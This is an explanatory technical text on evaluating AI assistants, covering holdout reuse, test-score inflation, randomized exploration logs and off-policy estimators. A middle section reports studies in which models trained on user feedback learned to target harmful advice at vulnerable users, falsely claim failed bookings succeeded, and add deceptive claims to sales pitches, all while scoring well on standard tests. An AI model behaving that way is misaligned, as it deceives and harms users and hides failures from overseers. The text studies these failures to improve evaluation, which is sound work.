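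In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used random data to show the danger of reusing a held-out set. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random yes-or-no label. No classifier can predict such labels correctly more than half the time. Their simulated analyst searched the training data for variables that seemed to correlate with the label, checked each on the held-out data, and discarded those that didn't show the same correlation there. A classifier built from 500 of the remaining variables appeared to be more than 63 percent accurate on both sets.

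The classifier reaches 63 percent accuracy by combining about 500 variables, even though checking each one against the held-out data reveals almost nothing. A variable was kept only if its correlation with the label was at least one standard deviation from zero in both sets, and in the same direction. By luck alone, 32 percent of variables pass the first check and 16 percent of those pass the second, which leaves about 500 of the 10,000. On the held-out data, the kept variables have an average correlation of about 0.015 with the label. Adding up 500 of them shifts the total by 500 × 0.015 = 7.5 in the right direction, against a random spread of √500 = 22.4. This shift of 0.34 standard deviations is enough for 63 percent accuracy.

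Dwork and colleagues' solution is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the held-out data. For an AI assistant, it could work like this:

1. Developers split their tasks at random into a development set, which they can study freely, and a held-out set, which they can't see.
2. They submit a model, and the algorithm calculates its score on both sets.
3. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds a little random noise, it returns the development score. Developers learn only that the two scores roughly agree.
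4. If the difference is larger, it returns the held-out score with some noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering, and the developers need new held-out tasks.

The number of held-out examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, and roughly with the square root of the budget. Developers can therefore check many models, as long as they seldom overfit the development set. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false discovery. When the researchers made 20 of the variables informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier. The experiment used a threshold of 0.04, so a reported accuracy could be off by about 4 percentage points. Its settings were also smaller than the mathematical guarantee requires.

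Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied a simpler rule for machine-learning competitions in which entrants submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Under the Ladder, the leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. In one version, the margin is the standard error of the difference between the two submissions.

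The Ladder was tested against an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. The attacker submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that score better than chance, and takes a majority vote among them for each answer. If the leaderboard scores 4,000 yes-or-no answers, a normal approximation suggests that 400 random submissions are enough to reach an apparent accuracy of 57 percent, though the true accuracy is still 50 percent. Under the Ladder, the attacker learns something only when a submission sets a new record. Even if any improvement counted as a record, 400 random submissions would set only about seven.

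Let k be the number of submissions and n the number of held-out examples. With ordinary reporting, the attack can produce an error that grows as √(k/n). Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error grows no faster than (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). When n is 4,000, raising k from 100 to 10,000 makes the first expression ten times as large and increases the second by about 11 percent.

Ordinary competitors seem to do far less damage. Blum and Hardt rescored a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams. They found little overfitting under either rule, and the two rankings were nearly the same. They suggest that people who check only whether their latest attempt clearly beats their best one are already following something like the Ladder. This supports the view that using a test to reject models does less damage to it than training on it, at least when developers use the scores sparingly.

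The protection weakens if several teams check held-out results separately and share what they learn. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that if an entrant has M accounts, the Ladder needs a number of examples roughly proportional to M. If ten product teams at a company use the same held-out tasks, they should therefore keep one shared record of results instead of ten.

The Ladder can hide failures because it repeats the previous best score when a new version is worse. Thresholdout is more suitable for finding them, because when a model does well on the development tasks and badly on the held-out ones, the gap between its scores exceeds the threshold. Developers could also check only whether a version scores below a fixed minimum, and limit how many times they check.

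Both methods keep developers from overfitting to one sample. A busy product can avoid that problem more simply by computing automatic metrics on new sessions each time. Neither fresh data nor a reuse algorithm helps when the metric itself is wrong. A metric that favors long answers will do so in every sample, and a year of launch decisions based on it will favor them too.

### High-stakes and low-stakes school tests

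American schools provide some of the best evidence on what happens when one measure carries rewards and a similar one does not. In the 1990s, Texas students had to pass a statewide test called TAAS to graduate from high school. The results also affected how teachers and principals were evaluated, and sometimes how much they were paid. Teachers gave the test to their own students. The state published the questions afterwards, and each year's questions closely resembled those from the year before.

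A sample of Texas pupils also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which is a good example of a held-out metric. It had no consequences for the pupils or their schools, and teachers had less opportunity to prepare pupils for it because each pupil answered only some of the questions and trained administrators ran the sessions.

*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared gains on TAAS, the high-stakes test, with gains on NAEP, measuring both in standard deviations. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on TAAS rose by 0.31 to 0.49, depending on the pupils' ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of color. The TAAS gains were two to three times as large. Black and Hispanic pupils also improved more than white pupils on TAAS, so anyone relying on that test alone would have concluded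 that the gap between the groups was closing quickly. On NAEP, the groups' gains were almost equal.

Such a gap does not prove that nothing improved. In mathematics, fourth-grade NAEP scores in Texas rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, substantially more than in the country as a whole. TAAS gains from 1994 to 1998 were much larger, though the comparison is inexact because the years differ. Pupils had apparently learned more mathematics, but less than their TAAS scores indicated.

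The differences may also have arisen because the two tests covered somewhat different material. Teachers may have taught the TAAS curriculum well without improving the skills that only NAEP measured. Klein and colleagues quote the testing expert Robert Linn, who wrote that diverging trends should be investigated but don't prove NAEP right and the state test misleading. The same applies when acceptance rises and a held-out metric doesn't.

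Kentucky ran a similar program, called KIRIS. According to Education Week (1998), improved scores could earn the state's teachers millions of dollars in bonuses, while schools that did badly could face outside intervention. White (1997) reported in *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* that scores rose in every subject, most of all in reading and mathematics. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, Daniel Koretz and a colleague examined whether these large gains reflected learning or inflated scores. Klein and colleagues cite the study as part of the growing evidence that high stakes can distort scores and narrow what schools teach.

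An audit test can itself mislead if the share of pupils it excludes changes, as it did in Kentucky. The state's average fourth-grade reading score on NAEP rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998, a statistically significant gain. But according to an analysis published by NCES, the federal agency for education statistics, the test excluded pupils with disabilities or limited English who represented 8.9 percent of the weighted sample in 1998, up from 3.9 percent in 1994. If the additional 5 percent had scored 40 points below the rest, including them would have lowered the average by 2 points, about a third of the gain. A held-out metric for an AI assistant has the same weakness if the share of sessions it leaves out changes between versions.

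NAEP's protections also limited its usefulness. It didn't run every year or test every grade and subject, and it produced no scores for individual schools. It could show that something was wrong with the Texas gains, but not which schools had inflated scores.

### Why a held-out metric can miss a failure

Keeping a metric out of training doesn't guarantee that it measures the right thing. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give an example from an earlier generation of models. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on feedback from a second language model that played the users and rated the responses. They used the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as positive examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as negative ones.

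In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a problem such as gambling or drug use, and some gave high ratings when it encouraged the habit. The model learned to encourage the habit in these users, even when they were only 2 percent of the total. It recognized them from descriptions of their character and gave the other 98 percent appropriate advice. In a follow-up experiment with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the descriptions differed only in the user's favorite color, and the model learned to tell the two groups apart by it.

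The researchers then ran standard tests that had not been used in training. One sycophancy test used 1,070 quiz questions, some with a hint such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. Another checked whether the model praised a poem, argument or solution more when the user claimed to like it. A toxicity test had the model complete 400 sentences, 25 times each. Even when every simulated user in training rewarded harmful behavior, the scores often barely changed. When 2 percent of the simulated users did so, the therapy model scored the same as the original model.

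These tests missed the failure because they contained nothing that would trigger it, such as the history of a gullible user with a gambling problem. A larger quiz would not have helped, but a random audit of real sessions might have. If 2 percent of sessions involved such users, 300 random sessions would contain about six, and the chance of drawing none would be 0.2 percent. The reviewers would still have to see the user's history and recognize the advice as harmful.

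The result is more worrying because the attempted remedies fell short. Williams and colleagues mixed general safety examples into the training data, up to 75 percent of the total, which improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice. They also tried removing conversations that an AI judge flagged as harmful. In a booking task where the booking tool always failed, the original training had taught the model to claim success, since users couldn't see the error. When trained with the judge's filter, the model stopped falsely claiming success but learned to talk users out of booking. The judge often failed to flag this as harmful, although its instructions described hiding errors as deception.

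The users were simulated, which limits how far these results apply to real products. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected problems, and they acknowledge that some details, such as a tool that never works, are unrealistic. The experiment doesn't establish how often real training has this effect, but it does show that a model can score well on general tests while seriously harming a small group of users.

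El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had more success with separate checks. They trained two models of about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people, who chose between two messages. One training method used only the messages that the majority preferred, while the other also taught the model to predict the audience's comments. After training, El and Zou used GPT-4o to look for problems such as misrepresentation and disinformation, with separate instructions for each.

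The trained models beat the originals in every setting, with win rates 0.1 to 7.5 percentage points above an even split. Problems also became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem. For example, one trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. The audience saw only the pitches, so it couldn't have known the claim was unsupported. The checker also had the product description, so its errors were less likely to match the audience's. It examined the same kinds of message that the models had learned to write, whereas the quiz questions in the earlier study had little in common with a therapy session.

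The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell from 7.8 percent to 6.6 or 5.5 percent, depending on the training method, even though the audience preferred the trained model. Higher approval doesn't always come with more deception, so a team can't estimate one from the other. El and Zou also checked the audience's preference with real people, who chose the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent. This supports the gain in approval in the sales task but doesn't measure deception.

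The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. Relative increases can also make small changes look large. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57 percent under the simpler method, from 0.91 to 1.43 percent. With 1,024 test products, that is an increase from about 9 pitches to 15, which could easily be chance. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024, which is much too large an increase to be chance. A held-out metric for rare failures needs a sample big enough to distinguish real increases from random variation.

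## Randomizing what users see and logging what they did not see

Developers can calculate many held-out metrics, such as later bug fixes, only for suggestions that users saw. If an assistant is trained to withhold weak suggestions, developers lose these metrics for the ones it hides. They also get no user reactions to them, so when the assistant hides a good suggestion, no acceptance or complaint reveals the mistake.

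Developers can fill the gap with randomized exploration, which means randomly showing some outputs that the system would normally withhold or rank lower. They also have to record each output's propensity, the probability that the system would show it, at the time the system chooses.

### How a filter hides its own mistakes

Suppose a filter hides every suggestion whose predicted chance of acceptance is below 25 percent. If it predicts 40 percent for a suggestion that users accept 10 percent of the time, it shows the suggestion, users reject it, and the next round of training can correct the prediction. If it predicts 10 percent for a suggestion that users would accept 40 percent of the time, it hides the suggestion, and the log has no user response that could correct the prediction. Retraining on the log removes the first kind of error and leaves the second, so the filter tends to end up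 hiding too much. It can also keep hiding suggestions that have become good because the underlying model improved.

In *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025), a filter cut the number of suggestions shown from 2,319 to 1,422, and the acceptance rate rose from 18.4 to 34.2 percent. The rise is much too large to be due to chance, but the acceptance counts don't include reactions to the suggestions the filter hid.

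Mozannar and colleagues could estimate how many useful suggestions their filter would hide because they tested it on suggestions that programmers had already seen. At a cautious setting, it hid 25 percent of them, and programmers had rejected about 95 percent of those. The hidden suggestions that programmers had accepted made up roughly 6 percent of all acceptances. GitHub later added a minimal version of the filter to Copilot. Once such a filter is running, developers can't repeat this estimate on new logs unless they show users some of the suggestions it would otherwise hide.

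*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) explains that JetBrains, which makes code editors, has to disable its existing filters that hide some code suggestions to collect unbiased data for new ones. This seriously worsens the product for users, so the team has a much smaller training set for the filter that judges finished suggestions. Showing a small random share of the hidden suggestions would provide such data with less disruption.

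*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes an offline test that GitHub's developers use to check when a new model stays silent. They replay equal numbers of recorded situations in which users accepted a suggestion, rejected one, or received none. The test can reveal that the new model has stopped making suggestions where users previously accepted them. But where the earlier model offered nothing, the developers have no user reaction to compare with, and the result depends on an AI judge.

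The gap in feedback widens as a policy becomes more certain and shows some suggestions less often. If a situation comes up 10,000 times a day and the policy shows its suggestion half the time, developers get 5,000 reactions. If it shows the suggestion 1 percent of the time, they get 100, and at 0.01 percent they get one.

Learning slows down too. The reinforcement learning behind Cursor Tab, as Jain explains, needs the policy to behave randomly so that it can discover which actions earn a high reward. Let s be the probability of showing a suggestion, r the average reward for showing it, and 0 the reward for silence. The expected reward is sr. If the policy calculates s from an internal score z as s = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the slope of the expected reward with respect to z is:

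s(1 − s)r

The factor s(1 − s) is 0.25 when s is 50 percent but only about 0.0001 when s is 0.01 percent. A policy that has wrongly become almost certain to stay silent therefore corrects itself about 2,500 times more slowly than an undecided one.

### Ways to explore

The simplest method is to show a small random share of the suppressed options. Stripe, a payments company, does something similar with suspected fraud. It blocks payments that a model rates as risky, so it never learns whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk by Manapat, gives an invented example in which 100,000 payments score above the blocking threshold. The company lets 5 percent of them through at random, and 4,000 of these 5,000 are fraudulent. Weighting them as in the audits described earlier gives an estimate of about 80,000 fraudulent payments in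 the high-scoring group.

Manapat prefers to let more payments through near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and almost none where fraud is nearly certain. This makes better use of a limited budget, such as $10,000 a month in deliberate fraud losses. But a payment that gets through on a 1 in 10,000 chance counts as 10,000 payments, so Stripe's first chart of its model's performance over a moving 90-day window jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window. An unwanted code suggestion does much less damage than a fraud, so developers of an assistant can give every harmless suggestion a minimum chance of being shown, such as 1 percent.

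Another method is to sample among several candidates. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes how Microsoft did this on the MSN homepage, which served tens of millions of users. For the most prominent position, the system picked a random article from the editors' selection 33 percent of the time and otherwise picked the one it predicted would do best. With 20 articles, the propensity of the article with the best prediction is 0.67 + 0.33/20, or 68.65 percent, and every other article's is 1.65 percent.

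In A/B tests against the editors' own ordering, the system raised the click rate by more than 25 percent in one part of the page and by 5.3 percent in another that received ten times the traffic. Agarwal and colleagues don't say how many clicks were lost to the random choices. The loss was probably modest because the editors had approved every article. A coding assistant could likewise generate a few suggestions, discard those that fail its checks, and choose among the rest at random. Language models already draw their words at random, but any particular long text is so improbable that the same one rarely comes up twice. Propensities are much easier to use when the choice is among a few candidates.

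Developers can also randomize a threshold. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) reports an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which placed an ad prominently only if it scored above a minimum. For each page, the researchers multiplied the minimum by a random number that averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95 percent of cases. They collected 22 million pages over five weeks and used them to predict the effect of lowering the minimum by 18 percent. The predictions closely matched the results from a separate group of pages where they had lowered it. Randomization slightly increased the number of prominent ads per page but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

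The same multiplier would move an assistant's 25 percent threshold between about 13 and 44 percent. A suggestion that the filter rates at 20 percent would appear 28 percent of the time, but one rated at 5 percent would appear about once in ten million. Randomizing the threshold therefore helps tune it but can't reveal a suggestion that the filter badly underrates. The Bing estimates also became very uncertain outside the range that the experiment had covered.

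Users can supply some of the missing data by requesting suggestions themselves. Mozannar and colleagues recommend a keyboard shortcut that reveals a hidden suggestion, and *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) trains a filter on data that labels a suggestion as helpful if the user requested it and then accepted it. These reactions are worth logging, but they don't replace reactions to suggestions shown at random, because users who ask for help are more likely to want it.

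### An example with a faulty filter

Suppose an assistant suppresses 1,000,000 suggestions a day and shows a random 1 percent of them. Users accept 1,500 of these 10,000, so they would have accepted about 15 percent of all the suppressed suggestions, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 14.3 to 15.7 percent. With a threshold of 25 percent, this average gives no cause for concern. Breaking it down by programming language shows a problem:

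| Language | Suppressed suggestions shown | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5,000 | 700 | 14% |
| TypeScript | 3,000 | 390 | 13% |
| Java | 1,500 | 210 | 14% |
| Rust | 500 | 200 | 40% |

The interval for Rust is about 36 to 44 percent, well above the threshold. The filter is hiding around 50,000 Rust suggestions a day, and users would have accepted about 20,000 of them. An ordinary dashboard wouldn't show the mistake, because hidden suggestions don't count toward the acceptance rate.

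A rare language might have only five suggestions in the sample, too few for the acceptance rate to mean much. Developers can show 10 percent of the suppressed suggestions in that language instead of 1 percent, as long as they record the different propensity. They should also compare the filter's predicted acceptance rate with the actual rate at each level of prediction, since a fault may affect suggestions of a certain length or in a certain kind of file in every language.

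### What to put in the log

Each decision needs its own record, with an identifier that links it to the user's later reaction. The record for one of the Rust suggestions might look like this:

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The information the system used, as it was at that moment | Rust file, 212 lines, previous suggestion rejected |
| Candidates | Every option, including showing nothing, with its score | Four-line suggestion, predicted acceptance 12%; nothing |
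| Propensity | The probability of each option | 1% for the suggestion, 99% for nothing |
| Option shown | The system's choice and what actually appeared | Suggestion chosen and displayed |
| Model version | Versions of the model, the filter and the exploration rule | Model 41, filter 17, rule 3 |
| Later outcome | The reaction and the length of the waiting period | Accepted; unchanged after ten minutes |

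Developers also need to record every decision to show nothing, or at least a random sample of these decisions. Otherwise they can't tell how many hidden suggestions each displayed one represents.

The waiting period should be the same for every option. On MSN it was ten minutes, and an article without a click by then counted as not clicked. If the system learned from each click as soon as it arrived, articles that attract fast clicks would temporarily look better than articles people take longer to choose. A coding assistant that waited a few seconds for acceptances but ten minutes for deletions would have a similar bias if it trained on incomplete records.

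### Two meanings of counterfactual logging

Counterfactual logging can mean recording propensities and the options that users were not shown. Developers can use these records to estimate how a different policy would have performed, with methods that the next section explains.

In A/B testing, counterfactual logging often means recording what the other version would have shown. Suppose two versions of an assistant make the same decision on 95 percent of requests. On the other 5 percent, the new version raises the share of requests that end in an acceptance by 2 percentage points. Across all requests, the difference is only 0.1 points, and detecting a difference one-twentieth the size takes about 400 times as many requests. If both versions' decisions are in the log, developers can limit the comparison to requests where the decisions differ. They then need about 1/400 as many requests, but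 only one request in 20 qualifies, so the test needs roughly one-twentieth of the traffic.

This logging is particularly useful for testing a filter. In JetBrains' A/B tests, filters raised the acceptance rate by 33 to 48 percent, depending on the language. The share of code that came from completions fell by 10 to 14 percent, although the tests were too small for that drop to be statistically significant. Developers can also run the filter silently for the control group and log its decisions. Those users still see the suggestions it would have hidden, and the ones they accept show how much useful code it withholds.

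Running both versions takes more computing power, and the one whose output is hidden must not delay what the user sees. The extra record contains no user reaction to the hidden output, so developers still have to infer that reaction from users in the other group.

### Errors that ruin the logs

Agarwal and colleagues deliberately added errors to one day of MSN data. They trained a policy on the damaged records, used those records to estimate its performance, and compared that estimate with the policy's performance on separate, correct records. With undamaged records, the two figures always agreed to within 5 percent.

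| Error added | Factor between the two figures |
|---|---|
| Overriding 10% of the choices but keeping the original probabilities | 3.0 |
| Using the system's choice as an input for learning | 8.7 |
| Replacing the browsing history in 20% of records | 1.2 |
| Deleting users' demographic data | 2.4 |
| Recording clicks on two popular articles too early | 1.3 |

Some of these errors arise when developers reconstruct propensities afterwards instead of saving them. MSN deployed a new model every five minutes, and separate programs kept updating users' browsing histories. Rerunning an old request through the current system can therefore give a different probability from the original. As a check, Agarwal and colleagues stored the policy version behind each decision and generated the decision's random number from the event's identifier, so that they could reproduce the choice exactly.

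Silent fallbacks can make the logged probabilities wrong. Suppose an assistant shows a certain suggestion 1 percent of the time, but also shows it whenever the filter fails to answer in time, which happens on 2 percent of requests. The true chance is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02, or about 3 percent. If the log records 1 percent, each display is weighted as 100 cases instead of about 34. Timeouts may also be more common in long files, in which case the extra suggestions aren't a random sample. The log should mark every fallback and record the intended choice separately from what was shown.

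Repeated draws cause a similar error. If an assistant draws a new random number at every keystroke, a hidden suggestion with a 1 percent chance of being shown each time has a 26 percent chance of appearing within 30 keystrokes. Reappearing suggestions also annoy users. When GitHub stopped Copilot from showing ignored suggestions again in another form, dismissals per user fell by 22 percent. Developers should therefore draw once for each suggestion and keep the result. Manapat recommends making one decision for a whole payment session, because a fraudster whose card fails will try again.

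Discarding sessions can also bias these logs, for example if the pipeline deletes sessions in which a bad suggestion crashed the editor. Counting records can reveal such losses. If the system randomly displays 1 percent of 1,000,000 suggestions it would otherwise suppress, the log should contain about 10,000 displayed suggestions, with a standard deviation of about 100. If it contains only 9,300, either records are missing or the system isn't randomizing as intended. The Copilot team makes the same kind of check in its A/B tests, looking for groups that didn't receive their intended share of users.

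### User cost, consent and risky actions

In the example, exploration shows users 8,500 suggestions a day that they reject. With 200,000 users, that is about one extra rejected suggestion per person every 24 days. If each takes five seconds to check, together they take about 12 hours of programmers' time a day, minus whatever time the 1,500 accepted suggestions save. Developers can limit the total time exploration takes and the number of random suggestions any one person sees.

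The logs also put privacy at risk, since both the context and the hidden suggestions may contain private code. Mozannar and colleagues used data from Microsoft programmers who had consented to its use, and an ethics board had approved the study. JetBrains collected raw code for its filters only from internal users, and it did not deploy the models trained on that code, because they might reveal sensitive information. Developers should tell users that some suggestions appear at random, explain what the log keeps, and let them opt out, although the results will then describe only the users who stayed in.

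Consent to random suggestions doesn't make it acceptable to randomize an agent's risky actions. A programmer can ignore a poor suggestion, but may not be able to recover a deleted database or recall an email. If an agent decides 1,000,000 times not to delete files, and random exploration reverses 1 percent of those decisions, it deletes files 10,000 times. Outputs that a safety filter blocks, such as dangerous medical advice, shouldn't be shown at random either. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* notes that even in advertising, some policies aren't worth exploring, for example because they are known to attract fraud.

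Developers can still randomize harmless choices, such as the order in which an agent presents two safe plans. The actions they exclude have a propensity of zero, so developers cannot learn from user data whether the agent was right to avoid them, however much they collect. They can instead try those actions in an isolated copy of the user's files, or have reviewers judge them without carrying them out.

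### Reactions are still not quality

Exploration gives developers a fair sample of how users react to suggestions the filter would normally hide, but it doesn't tell them whether those suggestions were correct. Before loosening the filter for Rust, developers should ask reviewers to run and test a random sample of the 500 suggestions, including the ones users rejected.

Showing users randomly chosen outputs restores more of a signal's diagnostic value if developers used the signal to select outputs than if they used it to train the model. If the system in the earlier bell-curve example selected its top 1 percent from a list of candidates, showing candidates at random restores the full range of outputs, and the correlation between signal and quality in that sample rises from 0.30 back to 0.71. If training changed the model, every candidate comes from the changed model, so one that has learned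 to write convincing but incorrect code will produce it in the random sample too.

A small random sample also can't show how people would behave if the system displayed everything it now hides. JetBrains set a filter to block about 20 percent of completion requests, but completions generated per user fell by only 13.8 percent, because users changed how they worked and created more opportunities for suggestions. The Bing researchers left such reactions by users and advertisers out of their estimates. To measure slow changes in habits, developers need control groups that last for months.

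## Estimating a new version's results from old logs

Developers who record propensities can also use their logs to estimate how a new policy would perform before any user sees it. This method, called off-policy evaluation, works best when the new policy chooses among outputs that users have already seen. It can estimate acceptance, correctness or any other outcome in the log, and the choice of outcome can matter more than the choice of formula.

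Suppose an assistant answers one kind of request with either a short suggestion (A) or a longer, more polished one (B). The old policy chose at random, with a 90 percent chance of A. Reviewers later checked all 1,000 suggestions it showed. The new policy would usually choose B.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown | 900 | 100 |
| Accepted | 300 (33.3%) | 45 (45%) |
| Correct | 270 (30%) | 20 (20%) |
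| Probability under the old policy | 90% | 10% |
| Probability under the new policy | 20% | 80% |

Under the old policy, users accepted 34.5 percent of the suggestions, and 29 percent were correct.

### Inverse propensity scoring

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) gives a logged result more weight if the new policy would choose that option more often than the old one did:

IPS estimate = (1/n) Σ wₖrₖ, with wₖ = ν(aₖ|xₖ)/μ(aₖ|xₖ)

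Here n is the number of logged decisions, and Σ sums over them. For decision k, xₖ is the context, aₖ is the option shown, and rₖ is the outcome, which is 1 if the user accepted and 0 otherwise. The old policy shows option a in context x with probability μ(a|x), the logged propensity. The new policy would show it with probability ν(a|x). The weight wₖ is ν(aₖ|xₖ) divided by μ(aₖ|xₖ).

In the example, each A has a weight of 0.2/0.9 = 0.222 and each B a weight of 0.8/0.1 = 8. The estimated acceptance rate is (300 × 0.222 + 45 × 8)/1,000, or 42.7 percent.

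IPS is unbiased, meaning its estimates would average out to the true value if developers repeated the logging many times. The old policy shows option a with probability μ(a|x), and the formula multiplies the outcome by ν(a|x)/μ(a|x). The two μ's cancel, so option a contributes ν(a|x) times its average outcome, just as it would under the new policy. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, set out two conditions for this to hold. The propensities must be right, and the old policy must have had some chance of showing every option that the new one might show. Statisticians call the second condition overlap, or full support.

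The drawback of IPS is its variance. In the example, 45 acceptances of B account for 36 of the 42.7 percentage points, and the standard error is 5.2 points. As *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) points out, the variance has no upper limit, because a propensity close to zero can produce a very large weight.

### The self-normalized estimator and effective sample size

The self-normalized estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

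Self-normalized estimate = Σ wₖrₖ / Σ wₖ

With full overlap, the weights average 1 in the long run, but the average in any one log can be higher or lower by chance. If the old policy had happened to show B 110 times, with the same acceptance rates, the average weight would have been 1.08. IPS would then have given 46.2 percent, and the self-normalized estimate would have been 42.9 percent. If users had accepted every suggestion in that log, IPS would have given an impossible 108 percent, and the self-normalized estimate would have been 100 percent. In the original example, the weights average exactly 1, so both estimators give 42.7 percent, but self-normalizing lowers the standard error from 5.2 to 4.0 points.

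The self-normalized estimator is slightly biased because it divides one random quantity by another, and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. With full overlap, the bias shrinks to zero as the log grows. *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2023) found that self-normalizing can reduce the error when some weights are very large, but that in other cases it made no real difference or made the estimates slightly worse.

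Another remedy is to cap large weights, which can introduce a much larger bias. With a cap of 4, IPS would estimate an acceptance rate of only 24.7 percent in the example. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) found self-normalizing more effective in practice. It also recommends checking the effective sample size, which estimates how many of the logged decisions are usable:

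Effective sample size = (Σ wₖ)² / Σ wₖ²

In the example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 6,444, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/6,444, or about 155. The 1,000 logged decisions are roughly as informative about the new policy as 155 decisions made by that policy. The paper follows the statistician Art Owen's advice to reject an estimate when the effective sample size is below 1 percent of the log; here it is 15.5 percent.

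### The doubly robust estimator

Developers can also train a model to predict the outcome of each option and average its predictions over the new policy's choices. This is the direct method, and it is biased if the predictions are wrong. The doubly robust estimator starts from the same predictions and uses the logged outcomes to correct them:

Doubly robust estimate = (1/n) Σ [r̂(xₖ, ν) + wₖ(rₖ − r̂(xₖ, aₖ))]

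Here r̂(x, a) is the predicted outcome of option a in context x, and r̂(x, ν) is the average of these predictions over all options, weighted by the new policy's probabilities.

Suppose the model predicts an acceptance rate of 30 percent for A and 60 percent for B. The direct method gives 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 60 = 54 percent. Users accepted 30 more A's than predicted and 15 fewer B's. The correction is (30 × 0.222 − 15 × 8)/1,000, or −11.3 points, so the doubly robust estimate is 42.7 percent.

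The doubly robust estimator is unbiased if either the propensities or the predictions are right. Suppose the log wrongly records propensities of 95 percent for A and 5 percent for B. IPS then estimates an acceptance rate of 78 percent. If the model predicts the true rates, its errors average zero for each option, so the doubly robust estimate stays at 42.7 percent whatever the weights. But if the predictions are also wrong, at 30 and 60 percent, the doubly robust estimate is 30.6 percent, slightly further from the truth than the direct method's 54 percent.

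The guarantee also requires developers to train the prediction model on data outside the log they are evaluating. Otherwise the model may have memorized some of the outcomes, and its errors will look too small.

### Acceptance rises while correctness falls

Off-policy evaluation predicts that acceptance will rise from 34.5 to 42.7 percent, which looks like a good reason to release the new policy. But the same weights can be applied to the reviewers' verdicts:

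(270 × 0.222 + 20 × 8)/1,000 = 0.22

Correctness would fall from 29 to 22 percent. Neither change is likely to be due to chance. The 95 percent intervals are about 1 to 15 points for the rise in acceptance and 1 to 13 points for the fall in correctness.

Both calculations are right. Off-policy evaluation corrects for which options the old policy showed, but it can't correct for a signal that no longer measures quality. A larger log or a better estimator would only make the forecast of acceptance more precise. Developers should run the evaluation on audited outcomes as well as usage signals.

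They can also use it to predict how well a signal will detect failures. Suppose that of the 630 incorrect A's users rejected 540, and of the 80 incorrect B's they rejected 50. Under the old policy, rejection had a recall of 590/710, or 83 percent. Under the new one it would be:

(540 × 0.222 + 50 × 8)/(630 × 0.222 + 80 × 8) = 520/780 = 67 percent

This forecast covers only the loss from showing B more often. If the developers also retrain the model and its mistakes become more convincing, recall could fall further.

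Reviewers don't have to audit the whole log. Most of the uncertainty comes from B, so they could check all 100 B's and a random 90 of the 900 A's, and count each audited A ten times. The standard error of the new policy's estimated correctness would be 3.3 points after these 190 reviews, compared with 3.2 points after all 1,000. The old policy's correctness would be less certain, because it mostly shows A.

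### Options the old policy never showed

*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) warns that logs without full support can badly mislead a system that learns from them. Suppose a different new policy would show A 45 percent of the time, B 5 percent, and a new option C the other 50 percent. Every logged decision has a weight of 0.5, so IPS estimates an acceptance rate of 17.25 percent, as if users would reject every C. The self-normalized estimate is 34.5 percent, as if they would accept C as often as the logged mixture of A and B. The true rate could be anywhere from 17.25 to 67.25 percent.

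The problem shows up in the average weight, which is 0.5 instead of about 1. The effective sample size is nevertheless 1,000, the best possible value, because all the weights are equal. Developers should therefore check the average weight first.

This matters even more if developers use the estimates to choose among many candidates. A policy that shows C 99 percent of the time and B 1 percent gets a self-normalized estimate of 45 percent, higher than the policy in the main example, although the log has no data on 99 percent of its choices. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) explains that when the self-normalized estimate is the optimization target, training can raise it by moving the policy away from the logged data.

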